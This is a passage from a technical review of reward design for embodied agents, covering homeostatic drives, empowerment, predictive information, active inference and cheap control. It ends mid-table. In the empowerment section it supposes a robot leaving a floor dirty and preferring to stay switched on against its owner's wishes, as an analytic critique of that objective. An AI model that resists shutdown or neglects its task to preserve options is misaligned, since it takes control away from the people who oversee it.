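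The agent could see only the nine squares around it, and it started in the middle of the grid, where there was almost nothing to detect. It therefore had to find each resource before it could learn what the resource was worth, all within a single life of 30,000 steps and while its levels kept falling.

The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action. Its reward was the drop in the combined drive, with the exponents from the two-store example ($n = 4$ and $m = 2$). The modular agent had four smaller networks with about the same total number of parameters. Each network received all the same information but was rewarded only for its own need. To choose an action $a$, the agent added up the four estimates and took the action with the highest total:

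$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i(a).$$

Suppose a food learner estimates a return of 3 for going left and 2 for going right, while a water learner estimates 0 and 4. The totals are 3 for left and 6 for right, so the agent goes right. The food learner alone would have chosen left, but it now learns how going right affects the food level, and it may find something useful there. Dulberg and colleagues describe this as one learner's exploitation being another's exploration. An agent with a single learner has no such disagreement to lead it to unfamiliar places, so it depends more on random moves.

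Dulberg and colleagues tested this by varying how long the agents took to go from entirely random moves to 1 per cent random moves. The single learner did better with a longer period of random exploration. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners when this period lasted only one step. Dulberg and colleagues had tuned the settings for the single learner and then used the same ones for the modular agent, so the single learner wasn't a weak baseline.

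Halfway through training, they also tested how the agents coped with a sudden change by fixing one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single learner lost control of its other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its other three stable.

This second result may have more to do with the reward than with the number of learners. The fixed level was 15 units from its set point, so it added a constant $15^4$ to the sum inside the combined drive. When another level rose from 4 units below its set point to 3 below, the reward was

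$$\sqrt{15^4 + 4^4} - \sqrt{15^4 + 3^4} \approx 0.39.$$

The learner responsible for that level in the modular agent would have received $4^2 - 3^2 = 7$ for the same improvement. The single learner's reward for meeting its remaining needs had therefore almost disappeared. The 2022 comparison didn't test a single learner with a plain sum of squared deviations, which would have shown whether the architecture or the formula made the difference.

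A later paper from the group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), tested modular agents in various simulated environments. The agents again explored without being forced to, coped better with changing environments, and still regulated themselves well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes the last two advantages to better exploration and more efficient representations in the networks.

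Separate learners could reduce the designer's work on the exploration schedule. The designer would still have to compare the needs with each other, because adding the learners' estimates gives more influence to the learner with larger rewards. Measuring food in units half as large, for example, would double every deviation in food and quadruple the food learner's rewards.

### When another agent's hunger counts

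*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) studied whether agents that regulate their own bodies would also help each other. Its simplest environment, in which one agent can eat its food or pass it to a partner, was based on experiments with capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh.

Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and it stays low until the agent gets food. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with food:

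| Version | Can it sense its partner's energy? | Does its partner's drive affect its reward? | What did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | It rarely shared |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | It rarely shared |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It shared often, whether or not its partner needed food |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It shared more selectively, when its partner was low |

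A short calculation accounts for this pattern. The drive is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, when energy is high and $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.00, when it is low, so falling from high to low raises it by 2.94. With coupling, the partner's drive counts for half, so feeding a hungry partner is worth 1.47. An agent with high energy that passes food instead of eating it takes a 10 per cent chance of raising its own drive by 2.94, an expected increase of 0.29. Sharing is clearly worthwhile if the partner's energy is low. If it is high, sharing only prevents an expected increase of 0.15, which is less than 0.29, so eating is better.

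An agent that looks one step ahead and can't sense its partner's energy should pass food when there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the partner's energy is low. The chance reaches that level after the agent has eaten for just two steps in a row, which fits the frequent sharing in the affective version.

Without coupling, the agent let its partner starve even though this ended its own episode too, because an agent with high energy gains nothing by living longer under this reward. At best its drive stays constant, which gives a reward of zero, the same as it gets after the episode ends. If the reward had been 1 for each step, a purely selfish agent would have had good reason to feed its partner every few steps. Yoshida and Man didn't test such a reward. Their results show that coupling was necessary for sharing with a drive-reduction reward, but a different self-interested reward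 might have led to sharing without coupling.

The same pattern appeared in two environments where agents could move. In one, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a five-square corridor and carry it to a partner at the other end. Each agent needed a piece of food about every 33 steps, and a delivery took about ten, so there was time to feed both. In the other, two agents moved around an open field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move. Its partner then had about 300 steps to bring it food before it died. Coupled agents learned to rescue their partners.

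These coupled agents received their partner's true energy level directly from the simulator. The follow-up study, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether an agent could infer that level instead. A fixed network turned each agent's energy into five visible numbers, a stand-in for facial expressions. The agent with food trained a second network to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied that network to its partner's expression.

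In the corridor, an unfed partner that starts at its set point dies after about 333 steps. Without coupling, episodes lasted 295 to 368 steps on average, whether or not the agent had trained its decoder. With coupling and a trained decoder, the averages rose to 2,147 steps for affective empathy and between 2,625 and 2,812 for full empathy. With coupling and an untrained, random decoder, they were still 1,125 to 1,628 steps, which the study calls unexpected and doesn't fully explain.

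Both agents also turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. An agent that learned from its own expressions could easily misread a partner with a different body, such as another model of robot.

### Adapting when food moves

When the researchers in the nutrition study changed the food, the agents kept their old eating habits because their policies were no longer learning. Meta-learning can avoid this problem by training a network with memory to adapt within an episode, which it can still do after its weights are frozen. *Emergence of Implicit World Models* (2024) suggests that homeostatic agents with recurrent networks might develop this ability and learn to model their environment implicitly.

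In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) tested the idea in a small task. At each step, an agent either rests or tries one of three places, only one of which has food. That place provides food 90 per cent of the time, and the food moves to a different place about once every 100 steps. The agent's energy falls by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.12 with each meal. The agent dies if its energy goes above 1 or below −1, and an episode lasts at most 2,000 steps.

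An agent that starts at its set point of 0 survives only about 20 steps without food. If it tries places at random, it gets food on 30 per cent of steps and gains an average of 0.036 per step, which isn't enough to cover the drain. To survive, it has to find the right place, keep using it and notice quickly when the food has moved.

The agents that succeeded had a recurrent network that received their energy level and their own previous action. They did better still when the input included the last four energy readings instead of only the latest one. A rise of 0.07 between two readings means the last action brought food, and a fall of 0.05 means it didn't. A version that received its energy level but not its previous action survived for long only when the food happened to stay in one place, since it had no record of which place it had just tried.

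Yoshida also tested a conventional meta-learning agent that received its latest reward as an input. The agents that had to infer the reward from their energy learned more slowly, but they did learn, so bodily signals could replace the reward as an input. The task had one internal variable and no external senses, so it doesn't show whether the same network could adapt in a world as complicated as Crafter.

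### Preparing in advance

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated rats learned to warm themselves before an ethanol injection. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, a preprint from October 2025, argues that earlier models like theirs couldn't adjust the strength of such a response gradually from trial to trial or explain how it fades when the injections stop.

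The preprint's main additions to the earlier models are a heavier weight on bad outcomes than on good ones and a separate unit that can suppress the learned response in certain contexts. With these additions, the model reproduced the warming response to the cue, the gradual development of tolerance and the rapid return of the response after it had faded. The rapid return makes sense if the agent had suppressed the response rather than forgotten it. The model fits the animal results more closely than its predecessors, but a designer has to specify more parts.

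In the preprint's next simulation, the model had several bodily variables that shared the same control signals. When some variables had much higher priority than others, a disturbance in one could spread until the whole system failed to return to its ideal state. The preprint compares this to illnesses in which the body regulates itself poorly, although a resemblance in simulation is weak evidence about what causes those illnesses.

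Agents can also learn to prepare without reinforcement learning. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* calculated the best policies directly for one-dimensional worlds and used an evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks for two-dimensional ones. When resources were sparse, the agents' planning included stocking up. This supports the view that the body, the environment and the cost function can favour preparation whichever algorithm finds the policy.

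### How strong is the evidence?

These experiments show that a reward based on a few internal variables can produce varied behaviour. They provide much less evidence that it does so better, or with less work, than a good task reward. Most compare one homeostatic agent with another. Dulberg and colleagues' carefully tuned single learner and Yoshida and Man's selfish agents both had homeostatic rewards. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues report that a food-capture reward failed, but it was a weak baseline because it took no account of hunger.

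A stronger comparison would give an ordinary reward the same amount of tuning. In some of these environments, a good one might be very short. The designer could give a reward of 1 whenever both agents had high energy in the food-sharing task, and 1 for every step of survival in the moving-food task. If those rewards worked as well, the bodily reward would have no clear advantage in these tasks. It might still have one when the body or the environment changed, but few of the experiments tested that.

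Much of the evidence also comes from one researcher, Yoshida, who wrote or co-wrote the work on survival agents, motor control, the physical robot, food sharing, moving food and nutrition. Dulberg and colleagues' work is valuable partly because it comes from a different group, but they studied whether to split the learner, not whether to use a bodily reward.

These agents also had few internal variables to regulate. The food-sharing and moving-food agents each regulated their energy, the nutrition agents regulated two nutrients, and the agents in Dulberg and colleagues' 2022 study had four needs. A household robot might have to monitor many more, including its charge, several motor temperatures and the wear on many parts. If it used a combined drive like the one in the 2022 study, a single sensor stuck at an extreme value could remove most of the reward for looking after everything else.

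## Can embodiment supply an objective without a task reward?

A homeostatic agent can learn without a reward for its task, but someone still has to choose its set points. Several research groups have looked for objectives that need neither a task reward nor set points, by measuring how an agent's actions and sensor readings depend on each other. The body and its surroundings determine that dependence, so in principle the same formula could work for any robot.

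### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it will later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 for small worlds with a finite number of states. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) extended it to continuous quantities such as angles and speeds.

The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts a message in by choosing actions and gets it back through its sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest amount of information that can get through. Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $X'$ the state that the agent senses after them. The empowerment of a state $x$ is

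$$C(x) = \max_{p(a)} I(X'; A \mid x) = \max_{p(a)} \big[\,H(X' \mid x) - H(X' \mid A, x)\,\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence. The difference is large when the agent can bring about many different outcomes and can predict which one its actions will produce. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and $e^{C}$ is roughly the number of outcomes among which the agent can choose. The formula has no reward in it, only the transition probabilities of the agent and its environment.

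Jung and colleagues explain the maximisation with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the agent chose evenly among all 100, it would almost always reach that state, and the information would be only about 0.056 nats. The information is highest when the agent chooses the one remaining action half the time. It is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, which is the value for two distinct options.

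We can compute empowerment for the two-store robot in its corridor of 21 positions, assuming it senses only its position. At each step it can move left, move right or stay. From the middle it can reach seven positions within three steps, so its empowerment there is $\ln 7$, or about 1.95. From the charger at the end of the corridor it can reach only four, so its empowerment is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With an empty battery it can reach only its current position, so its empowerment is $\ln 1 = 0$.

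### Balancing without a reward

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on three simulated machines. At each step, their agent used a model of the machine to predict the state each action would lead to, then chose the action whose predicted state had the highest empowerment.

One machine was a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it directly, so a controller has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. With five possible torques at each move, the agent looked three moves ahead and compared 125 sequences. It swung the pole up and balanced it, and its movements were nearly the same as those of an optimal controller calculated from an explicit cost function for reaching the top quickly.

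The agent also kept a bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. Many of its failures started from positions where no rider could have prevented a fall. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment because nothing the rider does after a fall makes any difference.

The hardest machine to control was the acrobot, which has two jointed segments, hangs from a bar like a gymnast, and can apply force only at the hips. It swung up and held a handstand. Full force in either direction is too coarse to hold that position, so Jung and colleagues had added a third action, a balancing controller they derived from the equations of motion near the handstand. Empowerment determined when the agent used this controller, but the controller is useful only for balancing in a handstand.

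In another test on the pole, the empowerment agent had to learn the model as it went along. It settled on good behaviour after 3 episodes, whereas R-MAX, a standard algorithm that learned from the explicit cost function, took between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided up the states. R-MAX's final behaviour was somewhat better by that cost function. The difference in speed is partly due to the models as well as the objectives, because the empowerment agent's model, unlike R-MAX's grid, could generalise from a few observations.

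All three machines have a position from which small actions lead to very different futures, and it is also the position people want. Jung and colleagues describe these as survival-type tasks, in which an agent must avoid states where it can no longer do anything. In smooth physical systems, looking a short way ahead is often enough to show which direction leads away from such states.

### When having more options is the wrong goal

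Empowerment gives the wrong behaviour when nothing in the system's dynamics sets the desired state apart. Jung and colleagues give the example of holding the pole at an oblique angle, where an agent that maximises empowerment will still bring it upright. In a maze with an arbitrary goal, the agent will tend to wait somewhere central, which is sensible before the goal is known but doesn't help it reach the goal afterwards.

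The two-store robot would do badly too. With a three-step horizon, every position at least three steps from both ends of the corridor has the same empowerment, so the robot would leave the charger and stay somewhere in between. Its empowerment would start to fall only when it had fewer than three steps of charge left, and by then it could not reach a charger three or more steps away. A longer horizon would solve this, but each extra step triples the number of action sequences, and the amount of computation Jung and colleagues' method needs grows with the square of that number.

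An agent that keeps its options open may also leave a job unfinished. Suppose the robot can sense whether the patch of floor in front of it is dirty. While the patch is dirty, the robot can mop it or leave it, so two outcomes are possible. Once the patch is clean, the robot cannot make it dirty again, so only one outcome remains. Mopping would reduce its empowerment from $\ln 2$ to 0, so the robot would leave the floor dirty. A switched-off robot has no empowerment, so the objective favours staying on even when the owner wants it off.

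The designer also has to choose the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of noise in the model. Without noise, every action in a continuous world has a slightly different result, and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. With too much noise, the results of different actions become hard to tell apart. Jung and colleagues chose these settings separately for each machine and knew of no better method than trial and error.

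Details of the simulator can also affect empowerment. In a grid world where a taxi has to carry a passenger, Jung and colleagues found that empowerment rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, near the destination. These are the places where a taxi should go, but part of the rise at the destination came from a rule that moved the taxi back to the centre after each delivery. The programmer had included that rule to start a new episode.

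### Predictive information

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do. Predictive information depends on what it actually does, because it measures how much an agent's past sensor readings reveal about its future ones. Researchers usually simplify it to two consecutive readings:

$$I(S_t; S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t).$$

Predictive information is high when readings vary a lot but each one makes the next predictable. A leg that never moves scores zero because its readings don't vary. If the leg jumps at random between two positions, its readings have an entropy of $\ln 2$, but the uncertainty about the next reading is also $\ln 2$, so the score is again zero. A leg that steps through four positions in a fixed order scores $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. An agent that maximises predictive information should therefore develop varied, orderly movements that depend on its body.

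Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, used predictive information as the only objective for simulated robots that started with no knowledge of their own bodies. Because the robots' behaviour kept changing, the researchers calculated predictive information over a short moving window instead of waiting for the behaviour to settle. A humanoid robot developed a variety of movements that depended on its physics and surroundings, and parts of a physically connected system began to cooperate despite having separate controllers. Martius and colleagues also cite earlier work on a chain of linked robots, where the predictive information of a single wheel sensor was highest when the robots coordinated well enough for the whole chain to move around.

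They call this goal-free exploration. It can give a robot a repertoire of coordinated movements, but someone has to add a goal to get the robot to a particular place. They suggest using the repertoire in a second stage of learning or combining the exploration with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Adding predictive information to a task reward

Zahedi and colleagues, in a study first published in 2013, took the obvious approach of adding predictive information to a task reward:

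$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \beta\, I(S_t; S_{t+1}).$$

They set $\beta$ so that the added term was worth a small percentage of the highest possible task reward. They chose the cart-pole swing-up as one of their tasks partly because the two terms conflict there. A balanced pole hardly moves, so it has almost no predictive information. With a small weight on predictive information, the agents learned faster at first but did no better in the end. The choice of weight was critical.

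In another task, a six-legged robot had to learn to walk on flat ground. Its controller and reward were already well suited to the job, and the extra term made no noticeable difference.

The benefit was clearest when a similar robot had to climb out of a walled trap and received no reward until it was outside. The table shows roughly how many training updates the robots needed before they reliably got 5 metres clear of the walls.

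| Height of the wall | Task reward only | With 1 per cent predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The robots gained more when escape was harder. But after long training, the robots with the extra term did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that they could not generally recommend adding predictive information in this way. They also tried rewarding varied sensor readings without also rewarding predictability. This worked better than predictive information on the cart-pole and about as well in the trap, which suggests that much of the gain came from making the robots move around until they found the task reward.

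They proposed several changes, including multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, tried this with a simulated robot modelled on an ant, whose six legs had 24 controllable degrees of freedom. Ignoring some scaling, the reward at each step was

$$r_t = r_{\text{speed},t}^{\,\xi}\; r_{\text{info},t}^{\,1-\xi},$$

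where $\xi$ is the weight on forward speed. A robot that waves its legs in a rich, regular pattern without getting anywhere earns nothing, because its speed is zero. If the same weights multiplied the two rewards in a sum, it would still collect the information part.

Montúfar and colleagues trained 30 robots at each of five weights. The group with $\xi = 0.75$ had the highest maximum, mean and median speeds. With speed as the only reward, some robots learned quickly, but more than half made no significant progress. The researchers think the information term smooths out local optima, which are mediocre ways of moving that any small change makes worse. Speed and predictive information tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.79 across all the data.

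There is evidence that the multiplication did not cause the better result. In the supplement to the 2016 paper, a run with an ordinary weighted sum had a similar outcome. Montúfar and colleagues also cite another 2016 study, by Schossau and others, in which multiplying by predictive information brought no substantial benefit. Montúfar and colleagues had changed the learning algorithm, the type of controller and the robot since the 2013 experiments, and any of these could explain the improvement. They also stopped every run after the same computing time, when the robots with $\xi = 0.5$ were still improving, so the experiment doesn't show whether the information term does harm in the long run.

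In both studies, the designers still wrote a reward for the task, and they had one more weight to choose, for the predictive information term. This term sometimes made the task reward easier to learn from but didn't replace any part of it.

### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, has no separate reward function. The designer gives the agent a probability distribution over what it should sense, and the agent acts to make its observations match. In a common version, it chooses the policy $\pi$ with the lowest value of

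$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_o q_\pi(o)\,\ln\frac{q_\pi(o)}{p(o)}}_{\text{mismatch}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi(s)}\big[H(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Here $p(o)$ is the preferred probability of an observation $o$, and $q_\pi(o)$ is the probability the agent predicts for $o$ if it follows the policy $\pi$. The ambiguity term leads the agent to prefer states $s$ that it can identify clearly from its observations. For this term, the designer only has to supply a model of the sensors, but the preferences $p(o)$ need another source.

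Keramati and Gutkin noted a link between this idea and homeostatic reinforcement learning. If $p(h)$ is the probability of finding a healthy animal in the internal state $h$, we can define its drive as

$$D(h) = -\ln p(h).$$

Rare states then have a high drive, so an agent reduces its drive by moving to a more probable state. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiment used drives of this form.

For the two-store robot, the designer might choose a bell curve for each store. Up to a constant, the drive is then

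$$D(e, w) = \frac{(e - e^*)^2}{2\sigma_e^2} + \frac{(w - w^*)^2}{2\sigma_w^2}.$$

The mean of each curve is a set point, and its standard deviation determines a weight. If the designer gives charge twice the standard deviation of coolant, a shortage of coolant counts four times as much as an equal shortage of charge. The designer still makes the same four choices, but in different units.

The new units can help because it is probably easier to say how far a level may normally stray than how much worse a coolant shortage is than a charge shortage. A biologist can even estimate the normal range by measuring healthy animals. But a new robot has no such records, and records from a badly run robot would make an empty battery look normal.

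Expressing preferences as probabilities also requires choosing a scale for the drive. The earlier drive of $x^2$ for a store $x$ units from its set point corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.7 units. Under that curve, a store 4 units short is about nine million times less probable than one at its set point. Dividing the drive by 10 would reduce this ratio to about five. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this division does not change which policy is best, but it gives an active inference agent very different preferences.

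Matching a distribution can also produce behaviour the designer didn't intend. Suppose the designer writes that the battery should be full 80 per cent of the time and half full 20 per cent of the time, meaning only that full is better. An agent that maximises the average of $\ln p$ will keep the battery full. If the agent minimises the mismatch instead, it will let the battery be half full 20 per cent of the time, because that fits the distribution exactly.

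Specifying a low probability for an event also does not guarantee that it will be rare. Suppose a designer specifies that a car should crash on one step in a million and be moving on 90 per cent of steps. If it crashes on one step in a thousand, the mismatch is about 0.006 nats. If it moves on only 80 per cent of steps, the mismatch is about 0.044 nats. When the agent adds the two, moving too little counts about seven times as much as crashing a thousand times too often. The designer could fix this by giving crashes a larger weight, but that brings back the problem of choosing a collision penalty.

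### Cheap control

Researchers on embodiment often make a different claim, that a suitable body allows a simpler controller. Engineers call this cheap design. The standard example is a two-legged machine that Tad McGeer described in 1990. It has no motor or controller, and it walks down a gentle slope because of the way its legs swing. "Morphological computation" is a common term for the work that a body does in place of a controller.

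Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, worked out how large a controller has to be. Their argument starts from the fact that many policies produce the same behaviour. A knee can move only a little in a tenth of a second, so several different commands have the same effect, and a controller that can give one of them doesn't need to be able to give the others. The researchers define the embodied behaviour dimension $d$ as the number of independent ways in which changes of policy can change what happens. For the type of neural network they studied, a sufficient number of hidden units is

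$$m = |\mathcal{S}| + d - 1,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of different sensor states that occur during the behaviour.

They tested the formula on a simulated six-legged robot whose sensors and motors each used 48 bits. By their general bound, a network able to represent every possible policy for this robot would need up to about $4 \times 10^{28}$ hidden units. For one gait, which always keeps three feet on the ground, they counted 63 common sensor states and a dimension of 3, so the formula gives 65 units. They trained 100 networks of every size from 1 to 100 units, and the best networks came close to full walking speed at around 65 units.

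Part of this saving comes from the body and part from asking for only one gait. The gait came from the researchers, who programmed it with sine waves, recorded it, and trained the networks to copy the recording. The theory gives the size of controller needed for a given set of behaviours. Choosing the set is a separate problem, which Montúfar and colleagues describe as "in general not an easy task".

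Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, studied agents that were still learning. By "outsourcing" they mean outsourcing control, whereas Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues used the word for the reward. Langer and Ay simulated round, two-wheeled agents that had to drive along a track without touching the walls. They gave the agents wall sensors of seven lengths and measured two quantities. Morphological computation was the information that one sensor state gives about the next when the action is already known. Controller complexity was, in part, the information that the two halves of the controller exchanged.

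Among agents that had learned the task, those with more morphological computation tended to have less complex controllers, as the cheap design principle predicts. But the controllers of successful agents were more complex earlier, while the agents were learning how their actions affected their sensors. When Langer and Ay cut the connection between the two halves of the controller, the agents avoided getting stuck on about 8.0 per cent of steps, hardly more than agents that moved at random. Agents with an intact controller did so on 15.2 per cent. An agent may therefore need a more complex controller while it learns, even if its body allows a simple one afterwards.

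Langer and Ay wrote the objective into the algorithm as a single requirement, that the agent should not be touching a wall. They used this objective for every sensor length and both types of controller, so its complexity stayed constant while the complexity of the controller rose and fell.

A body can make a behaviour easier to control without making the objective easier to specify, because the controller only has to produce the behaviour, whereas the objective has to distinguish it from everything else the body could do. McGeer's machine can walk downhill without a controller, but a designer who wanted it to stop at a particular place would still have to specify that place.

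A body can also shorten the objective by making some mistakes impossible. In the walking task of Zahedi and colleagues, the robot's joints could not bend far enough for it to flip over, and its task reward was the distance it covered. The more flexible robot that Montúfar and colleagues trained in 2016 needed a small penalty for touching the ground with its head or rear. Limiting the joints can make such a penalty unnecessary, but shrinking the neural network cannot, because the robot could still fall on its head.

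## Is the specification work removed or only moved?

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin write that homeostatic reinforcement learning lets an agent learn to meet several needs without a reward defined outside its body. But someone still has to design a reward computed inside an artificial body, for example by choosing the exponents of the drive function. To see how much work a bodily reward saves, we have to count the design choices in the body and the environment as well as those in the reward.

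### Counting the choices in the nutrition experiment

The nutrition experiment is a good case for counting design choices because Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues published most of their values. The table shows where each choice appears with their reward, and where it would appear if a designer gave the same rewards using a rule based on outside events. It covers the plain metabolism, in which each nutrient simply drains and refills. The comparison is calculated from the published rules and is not a result that the researchers report.

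| Choice | Value in the study | With the bodily reward | With the rule over outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set points | 0 for both nutrients | Reward | Reward |
| Form of the drive | Sum of squared deviations | Reward | Reward |
| Scale of the bodily term | 100 | Reward | Reward |
| Posture target and its weight | Upright, 0.005 | Reward | Reward |
| Weight on motor effort | 0.0005 | Reward | Reward |
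| Drain per step | 0.00015 | Simulator | Simulator and reward |
| Gain from a ball of food | 0.1 | Simulator | Simulator and reward |
| Starting levels | Random, from −1/6 to 1/6 | Simulator | Simulator and reward |
| Clock and two meal counts | None | Not needed | Reward |
| Fatal limits | −1 and 1 | Simulator | Simulator |
| Food layout | Ten balls of each colour in a walled arena | Simulator | Simulator |

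The bodily reward removes four rows from the reward function, but only the clock and the meal counts disappear from the project. The researchers still had to choose the drain, the food's effect and the starting levels. They describe the two nutrients as entirely hypothetical, so they could not have taken these numbers from measurements of a real animal.

Some simulator choices matter as much as those in the reward. An agent that starts at a level of −1/6 has about 5,560 steps, or a little over four and a half minutes, before it starves. In that time, an agent that can't yet walk may reach food by accident. With fatal limits of −0.2 and 0.2, it could have as little as 11 seconds.

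Because the reward also includes a penalty for effort, the scale of 100 determines how much hunger counts relative to effort. It would be harmless if the drive were the only term. At a scale of 100, a ball of food adds up to 19 to the reward. At a scale of 1, it would add at most 0.19, while running all eight motors at full torque for five seconds would subtract 0.4 (if torque runs from −1 to 1), so the agent might get more reward by staying hungry.

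A designer who only wanted a balanced diet could write a much shorter rule than the one in the table, such as a reward of 1 for each ball whose colour the agent has not eaten in the last 667 steps. This needs two timers and one number, although the designer has to work out the number from the drain and the food's effect. The shorter rule also doesn't correct errors. An agent that ate only when the timer allowed, and arrived 100 steps late each time, would starve after about 51,000 steps. Under the bodily reward, a late meal leaves the agent hungrier, which makes the next one worth more.

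The bodily reward saves some work even here, because the researchers don't have to write the metabolism twice and the reward stays correct when the food changes, as it did in the feeding test. The study also used one reward for three metabolisms, but that saved less work than it seems, because the researchers had to write a new metabolic rule each time.

### When physics supplies the dynamics

In the nutrition experiment, the researchers had to build both the body and the environment. With a physical robot, nobody has to write equations for how the motors' temperature depends on the load, the airflow and what the robot has been doing for the last few minutes. The designer can install a thermometer and reward the robot for returning to a safe temperature.

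The limits may also come from facts about the machine. Yoshida and Man say that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because they are fundamental to whether the agent can keep functioning. That reasonably describes a motor's maximum temperature, which its manufacturer can find by testing, but not the limits of −1 and 1 in the nutrition experiment, which were fatal only because the researchers ended the episode there.

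A physical body also provides what Yoshida and Man call vulnerability, meaning that an agent in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself. An overheated motor may have to run at reduced power, so the robot takes longer to reach a cool place. Under the published rules of the nutrition experiment, however, an agent close to starvation is as strong as a well-fed one.

Even so, the designer of a physical robot has to decide what to measure. *AI-driven quadruped robots* (2026), a review, distinguishes several measures of energy use, including electrical power, mechanical work, energy per distance travelled, the change in battery charge and energy per task. These measures can favour different behaviour. For example, a robot that stands still uses little power but drains its battery without completing any task.

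Training is a larger difficulty. The nutrition agents each needed up to 87 days of simulated experience, and few people would run an untrained physical robot for that long while it repeatedly fell over. Designers therefore often train in a simulator, which needs a model of the battery and the motors. They can fit the model to measurements instead of inventing the numbers, but they now have to specify dynamics that a physical robot would have supplied.

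### When a designer invents the needs

A robot with a real body can still have invented needs. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes Mini, a social robot whose hunger, thirst, boredom and tiredness are processes in its software. In a test of 300 time steps, Mini's deficits started at 50 units, giving it a well-being of 50 out of 100, and its choice of actions then kept well-being at around 90. Well-being couldn't reach 100 because Mini can reduce only one deficit at a time while the others grow.

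Mini's behaviour depends on its internal state, but the designer, not physics, determines how fast it gets bored. To make the robot play more often, the designer can make boredom grow faster, much as they would raise the weight on playing in an ordinary reward.

Inventing the dynamics may still be worthwhile, because it can be easier to say how often a robot should get bored than to list the occasions on which it should play. But it is the same kind of work as before, and the designer has to train an agent and watch it to check what behaviour the invented body produces.

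### When evolution has done the search

Animals have bodies with real dynamics, and they inherit rewards that suit those bodies. Natural selection found those rewards over a very large number of lives. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, described this process as a search that a computer can imitate.

They start with a learning agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions it could use, and a distribution $P$ over the environments it might be born into. Living in environment $E$ with reward $r$ produces a life history $h$. A fitness function $F$ then scores the whole life, as reproductive success does in nature. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

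$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

The optimal reward problem is to find the best reward function $r$ for an agent whose success is measured by fitness $F$. The agent learns from $r$ and doesn't receive $F$, so the two can differ. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested whether the best reward is fitness itself, given at each step.

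Their first experiment used a version of the Hungry Thirsty task that Booth and colleagues later gave to human designers, with food and water in random corners of a 6 × 6 grid and a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, so thirst mattered only because it prevented eating. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers, as in the later study.

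The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. It gave 1 when the agent was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither, although agents were rarely in these two states. The reward included a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry, even though the fitness measure did not include thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents that gained too much reward from drinking stayed near the water and ate too little.

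A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly, although it matches fitness exactly. Singh, Lewis and Barto suggest that exploration explains this. The agent's estimates start close to zero, so a small penalty for hunger leads it to try new actions, as high starting estimates did in Müller and Kudenko's grid. A reward with no negative values doesn't have this effect. In Booth and colleagues' version, though, every available algorithm could learn from the same simple reward, so the best reward depends on the learner as well as the goal.

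A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent had to open boxes to get food, but for the first 10,000 steps the boxes were empty. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, so they already had the skill when food appeared.

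The difference between fitness and the best reward was greatest in a task from a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It couldn't see the worm from a distance, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird planned with a model that wrongly predicted worms where the bird had found them before.

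| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | 1.1 |
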